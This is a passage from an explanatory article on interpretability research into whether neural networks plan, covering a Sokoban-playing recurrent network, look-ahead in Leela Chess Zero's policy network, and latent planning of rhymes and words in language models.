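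The network builds its trails with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. The first kernels take the board as input. For the "down" channels, they mark squares below a box or above a target, and for the "right" channels, they mark squares to the right of a box or to the left of a target. Each route therefore starts from both ends. On a level of their own, Taufeeque and colleagues could see both routes in the activations by the second of the three rounds of computation the network does before its first move.

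Other kernels then extend these segments. If the player pushes a box down, the box arrives one square lower, so one kernel copies a "down" mark to the square below. A second kernel extends the trail backwards by copying the mark to the square above, because a box pushed down from there would arrive at the marked square. Turning kernels pass activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so a trail usually turns only when it can't go straight. In the level above, the "down" trail would run to the bottom wall, turn right, and meet the trail growing backwards from the target.

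These kernels amount to a partial transition model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Each kernel reaches only one square in any direction, so a trail can grow by about one square per layer. Trails on a large board grew seven to ten squares within the first four steps.

The kernels alone would extend a trail past the target or into a wall. Signals from the board and from the channels that represent targets prevent this by adding negative values at those squares.

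At this point the box's own square has both a "down" mark and a "right" mark, and the network has to choose between them. The weights between short-term channels for different directions are mostly negative, so a strong mark for one direction weakens the others on the same square, while each direction also reinforces itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and that in every round each becomes 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's. After one round they are 1.05 and 0.85, and after four rounds they are 1.75 and 0.15, so the gap has grown from 0.1 to 1.6.

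The actual network reinforces "down" slightly more than "right", which breaks the tie in favour of "down". It settled the direction at the box's square just before its second move, while other parts of the plan kept growing for two more rounds. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active, which is good evidence that these connections determine the choice.

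The player also needs a route. Player channels copy the box's trail, shifted to the square where the player must stand to push. They also extend their own trails from the player to the box. The next-action channels pick out the mark on the player's square and spread it over the whole board, where the network's final layers read it. After the move, the new board cancels the mark the player just used.

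### Abandoning a dead end

The equal-routes level has no dead ends, so Taufeeque and colleagues used another level, on a 20-by-20 grid, to show how the network abandons a route. The network worked backwards from the target and reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned along a passage that ended at a wall.

The wall produced a strong negative value at the end of the trail. The kernels that had extended the trail carried it back towards the junction, where it weakened the "straight on" mark. The network switched to the alternative direction, and the new trail joined the one coming from the box.

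The researchers made the negative values near the wall positive. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran through the wall to connect with the other trail. This is close to the experiment we would want as a test for search, in which changing the far end of a route changes the choice at its beginning.

They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that trap a box. Because they chose events that already looked like pruning, the percentages measure how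 often negative values caused those events, not how often the network prunes a route.

### Does the network depend on these channels?

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the mechanism matters in ordinary play, beyond a few demonstration levels, by clearing the memory of earlier steps from chosen channels. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared doesn't explain the difference.

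This is strong evidence that the network stores its plan mostly in the path channels. It doesn't confirm every detail of how the kernels extend and prune routes. The 10.5% loss also suggests that the other channels carry some useful information from step to step.

The researchers also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play, trying to change the network's next action. The table compares the results with those for the probes in their earlier paper.

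| What the researchers edited | Success with channels | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Player movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

For boxes, the margins of error overlap, so channels and probes do about equally well. For the player, channels are clearly better. Their score is still low, partly because the player channels affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included pushes.

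All four figures use the more generous way of counting successful edits. Using the stricter measure, which averages over individual edits, Taufeeque and colleagues had reported success rates of 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the player probe.

The channels contain information about the future that simple facts about the present board don't supply. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from such facts alone, and then from those facts together with the network's future moves. For box channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 21% with the board alone and 66% with the future moves included. The higher figure is still well short of a perfect correlation, but the researchers regard both as lower bounds because their simple model ignores, for example, rejected routes and unfinished plans.

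### The same design in other networks

A mechanism found in one network could be an accident of that training run, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. They replaced manual inspection with an automatic rule that labelled a channel if it predicted future movement accurately enough.

The rule found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels, as well as kernels that extended trails forwards and backwards. In most, directions also reinforced themselves and suppressed each other. The rule only partly matched the researchers' manual labels on the original network, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general resemblance between the networks.

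In the original network, the suppression between directions was already in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps. This fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million.

These networks all learned the same game, and their shared architecture is especially suited to planning by spreading trails. Bush and colleagues report evidence that a network of the same type uses a different, forward-facing kind of planning in Mini PacMan, another grid game. They also have preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

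### What remains unexplained

The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, then returns to the first, which saves walking. The largest gap in the explanation is how it decides when to switch, because the trails show only where each box should go.

Trails also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, if the box and target are no more than about 10 to 15 squares apart. Nobody has explained where this guidance comes from. Moving the player by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can change which route the network chooses, even when the change doesn't affect which route is better.

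Some of the answers may lie in the 21 unlabelled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues think these channels act only through the short-term path channels and describe them as heuristics that seem to matter more on difficult levels. If so, the network combines a fairly general way of finding routes with learned rules that favour or discourage particular routes.

The kernels are also less regular than the account of them suggests. The patterns for straight extension are clear when the researchers average over many kernels, but when they looked at individual kernels for downward pushes, they found the ideal pattern in many but not most of them. The average may capture the main effect of the weights but miss exceptions that matter on some levels.

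Another difficulty is that the network traces each box's route separately. The corridor level from the beginning is hard because pushing one box cuts the player off from another. A trail for the first box can reach the nearest target without showing that this push would put the second box out of reach. The player's own trails or the unlabelled heuristics may provide this information, but the published mechanism explains how the network routes a single box much better than how it avoids such traps.

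### From search to no search and back

Researchers have changed their minds several times about whether this is search. In 2024 FAR.AI, the research organisation behind these studies, released its copy of the network with a post called *Pacing outside the box*. The post called the network a mesa-optimiser because it did better with more time to think and tended to walk in circles before attempting a level. When the researchers gave it time to think at the start, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared, so the network was probably circling to gain time.

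A reader of the post asked how anyone knew that the network used the time to plan, rather than just to extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network would. A commenter also pointed out that the original definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an internal search, and the behaviour had not shown that the network performed one.

The October 2024 version of the team's first paper said that the evidence highly suggested search. In the 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues reported the opposite, with low confidence. They had found no values for plans, no match with the A\* search program, and no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. In one level the network first planned to push a box down and right and later changed that plan, but it could have been repairing a single plan rather than choosing between several.

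The study of the weights found two of the missing pieces. Two routes can be active at once, and suppression between directions selects one of them. The study's first version described this process as bidirectional search, in which one search runs from the start and another from the goal until they meet. The conference version uses the term "bidirectional planning" instead.

The network works out the consequences of pushes by spreading signals along the squares a box would pass through if the player pushed it. Thinking steps let these signals travel further across the board, just as they would let warnings travel further in a network that only spreads warnings. The network meets the three conditions for planning reasonably well, since it forms routes, drops some because of where they lead, and acts on those that remain.

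Search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm, and the Sokoban network has some counterpart to each.

| Component | In A\* | In the Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | The whole position | A separate trail for each box |
| Transition model | The rules of the game | Extension kernels and stopping signals |
| Guide to what to explore next | Moves made so far plus estimated moves to go | Straight lines before turns, and an unexplained pull towards boxes and targets |
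| Value for choosing a plan | Length of the finished path | Strength of the activations |

The last row is the weakest. Taufeeque and colleagues call the activations analogous to a value function, which in an ordinary search estimates how good an outcome is. The activations are similar in that dead ends lower them and stronger ones override weaker ones. However, a trail's strength also depends on how recently it started, how many turns it makes and how far it has travelled, all of which may be unrelated to where it leads.

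### A longer route that wins

The training reward was higher for shorter solutions. If the activations measured how good a route is, a shorter route should therefore have a higher value, other things being equal. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations don't capture plan length at all.

One test used a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network's memory was set so that it began with both routes drawn to within two squares of the target. The network extended both routes to the target and chose the 13-square one because its last stretch arrived with a stronger activation. When the long route began three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short route.

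The network normally favours short routes because trails grow about one square per layer, so a shorter trail connects sooner and then suppresses competing trails. This preference disappears when an experimenter gives the longer trail a head start.

The network's method can still reasonably count as search, because some textbook search programs work in a similar way. Breadth-first search examines everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on, until it reaches a solution. It finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of finished routes.

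In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues adopted a stricter definition, in which the choice between plans must depend on the plans' predicted outcomes. The network evaluates one aspect of an outcome, whether a route gets through, but it has little way of judging which of two successful routes is better. Its method is best described as a limited search over routes for individual boxes, guided by learned heuristics. There is no good evidence yet that it compares complete solutions to a level.

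The network therefore falls well short of MuZero's handwritten search. This also explains why the earlier attempt to find plan values failed. The researchers were looking for a number attached to each plan, but the network has many local activations that strengthen and weaken each other until one trail remains.

### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned optimiser that *Risks from Learned Optimization* described. They point to its planning process and to the activations that serve as its value function. They note that this value function differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step, but they consider the difference benign.

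In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues count a trained network as a mesa-optimiser if it considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. The Sokoban network fits this definition if "the best" can mean the route that connects first and most strongly. The researchers are more cautious about the criterion, and describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

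The stricter requirement, which Jenner raised about the chess network, is that the system represent its objective explicitly. There is a case that the Sokoban network does this. Some of its channels represent the targets. Trails grow backwards from the targets, and trails stop when they reach one. These signals direct the route-finding process and change with every level.

The target signals represent where boxes should go on a particular level. The more general objective, that boxes belong on targets, seems to be built into the kernels that start and stop the trails. Editing the target signals might make the network push boxes to a different square. It is much less clear that an experimenter could give the network a different kind of objective, such as keeping the boxes apart, without changing the machinery that finds routes.

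For comparison, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier FAR.AI project, describes a network that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the path remains. Because this works for any two points in a maze, the post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that it can pursue too narrow a range of goals to be much use for studying more capable mesa-optimisers.

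The Sokoban network is more sophisticated, since it has to work out pushes and keep plans for several boxes, but its range of goals is also narrow. It is a mesa-optimiser in roughly the same technical sense, but it gives little cause for the usual worry about them. Although it can find another route when a wall blocks the first, its only known departure from the training objective is sometimes overlooking a shorter path.

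## Do chess networks look ahead within a single forward pass?

The Sokoban network carries its plan from one move to the next and can extend it as it plays. A chess network that chooses its move in one forward pass cannot do this, so any look-ahead has to happen between its first layer and its last.

The best-studied example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The full program combines a network with a handwritten Monte Carlo tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. With one forward pass per move, such a network reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

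Leela's network is a transformer, the design that language models use, with 15 layers and about 100 million weights. It has a list of activations for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has one for each token. At the end, it calculates a move's score from the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that if the network represents future moves, it stores them in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

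### Puzzles that simple rules shouldn't solve

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight by moving it to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.

They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a known best continuation. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics might solve, they dropped every puzzle in which a much weaker network, with only 390,000 weights, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also dropped puzzles in which Leela's network gave any of these moves less than 50%, because they couldn't know which line a mistaken network might be representing. Finally, they required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or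 2.5% of the original set.

### The square where a later move lands

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a slightly altered version of each puzzle. A program tried small changes, such as removing a pawn or moving a piece, and kept one that made Leela's network much less likely to choose the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's choice. The researchers then copied activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

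The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late layers, as expected, because the network reads the move's score there. The third move's landing square was unexpectedly important in the middle layers. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so this reduction would take a move from 50% to about 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

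The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles.

### How the information gets back to the first move

Leela's network is a transformer with 360 attention heads, which are components that move information between squares. For each of the 4,096 (64 × 64) pairs of squares, a head calculates a number that determines how much information flows from one to the other. Patching one head, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

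This head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. In 29.8% of the puzzles, that link was the strongest of the head's 4,096 links. Cutting only that link reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. It also had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links together. In most puzzles, cutting the link had a smaller effect, so the network must have other routes for the information or depend less on it.

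Some other heads link squares according to how a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

To test this, they cut the links from the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would move there. They kept the link to the piece's starting square, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, had little effect. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the network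 evaluates a plan, because the damage depends on what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached.

They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each candidate square *y* the score

score(*y*) = (*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations for the first move's landing square, *h*ᵧ is the list for *y*, and *U* and *V* are grids of weights that the probe learns. This is similar to how an attention head compares two squares. With activations from layer 12, the probe chose the correct square in 92% of the test puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights managed only 15%.

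### What the selection does to the claim

Choosing positions in which a network would need to look ahead is a reasonable way to show that it can, but the results give little evidence of how often it does. In a post about the study, Jenner reports that the look-ahead mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from making very good decisions in ordinary positions.

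The selected puzzles are also unusual because the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually, the opponent is capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ. In those puzzles, cutting L12H12's link between the third and first moves even mattered less than cutting all its other links.

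The filter also can't exclude every heuristic. It removes puzzles that a network with 390,000 weights can solve, but Leela's network has roughly 250 times as many and could store much more elaborate rules.

### Patterns that cover several moves

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that the network might have learned such rules. It could learn that moving the knight to g6 is promising when the black king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 or a black knight guards h4. These rules would be a more complicated version of the corridor rule in Sokoban.

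Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt its choice of move. The commenter therefore argued that these methods can't distinguish pattern recognition from look-ahead even in principle, because the difference lies in how the network got the information. If a bishop had never blocked this kind of checkmate in training, a network that recognises patterns would miss the block, but one that looks ahead could still find it by considering the replies to the rook's move.

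Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. Suppose a network was trained on one position in which a bishop on h6 blocks a rook's checkmate from h4. What it learns might apply only to those squares, or it might extend to any checkmate along the same file, to every checkmate by a rook, or even to a rook that traps a queen. He thought Leela's network was somewhere in the middle of this range, and considered the attention heads the best evidence that the network uses the same mechanisms in many kinds of position.

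The commenter did not accept that look-ahead is just very broad pattern recognition. A human player can recognise a familiar combination at a glance, but calculating an unfamiliar one takes effort and can make the player nearly certain about a position unlike any they have seen.

### A test on composed problems

The commenter later tested the network on chess problems that people had composed to have hard-to-guess solutions. If the network finds a winning move by following the line to checkmate, it should also rate the position as winning. Leela's value head, a second output of the network, provides this rating by estimating the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

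The test used 1,895 problems with only one winning move, 1,274 of them forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves. The network chose the correct first move slightly more than half the time. It solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, although longer ones should be harder for a system that calculates. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% on the checkmates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% on the others. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even though the network had picked the winning move.

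The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's ability, but accepted that it might occasionally contribute. Jenner thought the problems might be so hard that the network often got the first move right only because it looked natural. He had chosen his own problems to exclude such cases, since the weak network would probably find a natural-looking move too. But he also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

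Later measurements partly support Jenner's reply. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) selected Lichess puzzles much as Jenner had. On the 23,601 puzzles the network solved, its average estimated chance of winning was 63.0%, much higher than on the composed problems.

They also explain why this figure can be well below 100% even when the network's top choice wins. The value head learns from the results of games, so its estimate should reflect all the moves the network might play. In theory, the value *V* of a position *s* is the average of the values after each move *m*, weighted by the probability π(*m*) that the network gives that move:

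*V*(*s*) = Σₘ π(*m*) *V*(*s* after *m*)

Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's estimate of its chance of winning is roughly the average of its chances after each possible move, weighted by the probability it gives each move. Suppose it gives the winning move a probability of 60%, with a 90% chance of winning afterwards, and its other moves leave a 10% chance. The estimate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. So a modest estimate is compatible with the network having found the win, although a completed calculation would give much more certainty.

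### From stored answers to search

Jenner suggested a scale that runs from a table storing the answer to every position to a tree search without any heuristics. Leela's network is far from both ends. The commenter expected a turning point along the way, where a network replaces much of its stored knowledge with a general procedure. Jenner couldn't identify such a point, but he expected that most of the network's weights store knowledge and patterns.

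Training a network on the results of a search doesn't show whether the network plans or follows heuristics. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind trained a transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program that relies heavily on search. The transformer plays without an external search. Jenner and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was about as good at tactical puzzles as the Leela network they studied. Leela's training is similar, since its policy network learns to match how often a tree search tried each move.

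Both networks therefore compress the results of many searches into a single forward pass. They might do this by learning which features a search tends to favour, by running a short version of the search, or both. One commenter on Jenner's post noted that adding layers to DeepMind's network seemed to stop helping after about eight, and took this as a sign of shallow look-ahead. But a network that relies on heuristics could also stop benefiting from extra layers.

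For predicting behaviour, it is more useful to ask which new situations a mechanism covers than to look for a sharp line between planning and heuristics. A memorised pattern covers positions like those it came from, while a mechanism that combines a future move with general facts about how pieces move can also cover combinations that never occurred in training. The piece-movement heads suggest that Leela's network has some mechanisms of the second kind.

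The critic proposed an experiment that could measure this. Researchers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict those checkmates by following the moves it has learned. Jenner expected this to work for a narrow theme but was less sure about a broad one. He thought the result would also depend on how much computation the two tasks share.

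### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. Patching that of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

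The mechanism also varies with the type of position. L12H12 is most important when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines.

L12H12 responds to the same arrangement at different distances. If the capture happens at the fourth move instead of the second, the head carries information back from the fifth move's landing square. A mechanism that works at several points in a line is more general than a rule about one fixed sequence, so this specialisation may be more than a collection of patterns, although some types of puzzle don't fit this account.

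Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network searches. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which the network was undecided between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles were suitable. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line.

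This is some evidence that the network represents two lines at once and that the later moves affect its choice. It resembles the test for search in which a wall at the far end of one route makes a network take another. But each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles, and two competing patterns could respond to patching in the same way. Cruz accepts that the results can't show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

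### Correct answers that don't become moves

Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles that the network fails. They worked out which move it would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. Playing strength rises with depth, from a rating of 1,082 at layer 10 to 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The full network has a rating of 2,268.

In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. To make sure the network could handle the winning line, they kept only puzzles in which it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

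| | Forgotten puzzles (8,648) | Solved puzzles (23,601) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move is top choice at layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Correct move is top choice at the last layer | 0% | 100% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Average estimated chance of winning | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| The same, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Full program plays the correct move, searching up to 128 positions | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |

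An earlier layer might have picked the correct move through luck or a simple heuristic. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same general pattern. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for that test.

They then tested whether the correct choice at layer 13 depended on this look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move ranked first at that layer. Cutting head L12H12's link between the third and first moves knocked the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information can take other routes. Still, in more than half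 of these puzzles there is no direct evidence that the network needed look-ahead to find the move.

### A preference for safe play

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned a general preference for safe play, and that its last layers apply this preference even when a risky move wins.

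To test this, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the network's move probabilities would change a feature *c* on average:

Δ*c* = Σₘ π(*m*) Δ*c*ₘ

Here Δ*c*ₘ is the change that move *m* makes. The late layers gave more weight than earlier layers to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

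The researchers then edited the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction of the edit from ordinary games and chose its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Within the set, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved.

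The 71.7% overstates how often the edit worked by restoring an answer the network had already found, because the same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the separate set that the network had not solved at any layer. The solution to nearly every forgotten puzzle starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggressive moves would help with many of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that such a push explains only part of the effect. Edits in random directions helped much less. The evidence for a preference for safe play is good, but nobody has traced how the network implements it.

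The network's training objective didn't reward these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. These positions probably never occurred in training, so the network seems to have applied a preference that works in ordinary games but fails here.

Search corrects the network here, unlike in KataGo, where a learned misjudgement misled the search. It can do so because the value head usually detects the win once the sacrifice has been played. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move the network chose.

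The last layer still helps overall. On the forgotten and solved puzzles combined, the full network gets 23,601 first moves right, while taking the move from layer 13 would get about 21,900 right. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one.

In a forgotten puzzle, the network can represent a winning line that raises the probability of the correct move without making it the top choice. It misses nearly 2,000 mates in two in this collection. Knowing that the network looks ahead is not enough to predict these failures, because they also depend on its preference for safe play and how strongly that preference counts against the result of the look-ahead.

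## Do language models plan words they have not yet written?

A language model, like Leela's network, computes each output in one forward pass. But it can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, so it could select a word several words before writing it. Researchers call this latent planning because the plan exists only in the model's activations, not in its written reasoning.

Most of the research uses rhyming couplets, because the need for a rhyme at the end of a line limits which words can come before it. Suppose the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. A model that plans picks a word such as "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads to it. Either model could produce "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so the finished couplet doesn't show which method produced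 it. Couplets also suit experiments because the rhyme comes at a predictable place and a program can check it against a pronouncing dictionary.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finished the carrot couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, as one would expect if the model had been writing towards "rabbit".

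They then suppressed both words, added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, and tried this edit at different tokens. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

The 70% figure measures how well the model can write towards a word that somebody else has picked, not how often it picks one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some features or because the model sometimes improvises. The model had two possible endings in its activations, but the experiments didn't show whether it compared the lines they would lead to.

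Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that both the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment. Other researchers have instead looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### Planning one word ahead

The carrot couplet meets both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The "rabbit" feature caused the model to write "rabbit" later, which the paper calls forward planning, and shaped the words in between, which it calls backward planning.

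A model can represent a word it will write later without using it to choose the words that come before it. When it reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is called, so "Austin" probably didn't influence that choice.

The simplest test of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an". Researchers gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" because the word after the article is "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but they could have done so without planning because "a" is the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. The two smallest models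 always chose "a", and the larger of the middle two did better than the smaller.

The smaller models could fail even when they were able to find the answer. In a similar test, a prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and ended with the unfinished sentence "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

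Feature circuits showed that features for "accountant" were active before the model chose between "a" and "an". When the researchers set such features to zero, "an" became less likely in cases the model had got right. When they multiplied the features by five, "an" became much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These two models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism, since they had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Neither edit had much effect on "a", which a model can choose by default.

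One objection is that the "accountant" feature might push the output directly towards "an", without any intermediate step. The researchers tested this by repeating the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, such as ones that promote "an". Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the researchers found similar planning features.

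This is good evidence of backward planning, but only over one word. It is also compatible with a fairly simple rule, "if the coming noun starts with a vowel, write 'an'". This rule looks ahead but doesn't require the model to compare alternatives.

### Whole lines of verse

The same Qwen-3 models planned much less when writing couplets. Given 985 first lines on 43 topics, the largest model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound also count.

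The feature circuits suggest that the larger models rhyme mostly by looking back at the previous line when they are well into the current one. In one example, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the model replied "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These caused the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it picked up the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led to "laid".

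To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning. But the words in the middle of the next line showed little sign of being chosen to lead to that rhyme. When the researchers gave a model an unfinished line and steered it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often whether it had written the line for the new rhyme or the old one.

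In a small minority of couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". Adding such features while the models wrote prose sometimes produced whole phrases that led up to the chosen word, more often in larger models. The models seem able to prepare a short phrase, but seldom a whole line.

### Steering 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report implicit planning, their term for latent planning, in all of them.

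Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they recorded its activations at a chosen token for 85 first lines with each rhyme, and calculated

*v* = 1.5 × (average activations for rhyme 2 − average activations for rhyme 1)

They then added *v* at that one token while the model read a new first line with rhyme 1. When they did this at the last word of the line, most models produced rhyme 2 about as often as they normally rhymed.

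That result alone doesn't show whether the model plans or improvises. A model that improvises also uses the first line when it chooses the rhyming word. If someone has changed the activations for "brick" to resemble those for words like "rain", that model will rhyme with "rain" instead.

Maar and colleagues also examined the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure such changes, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the rest of the second line leads towards a rhyme, the model should often choose a word with that rhyme even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and lines written under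 steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

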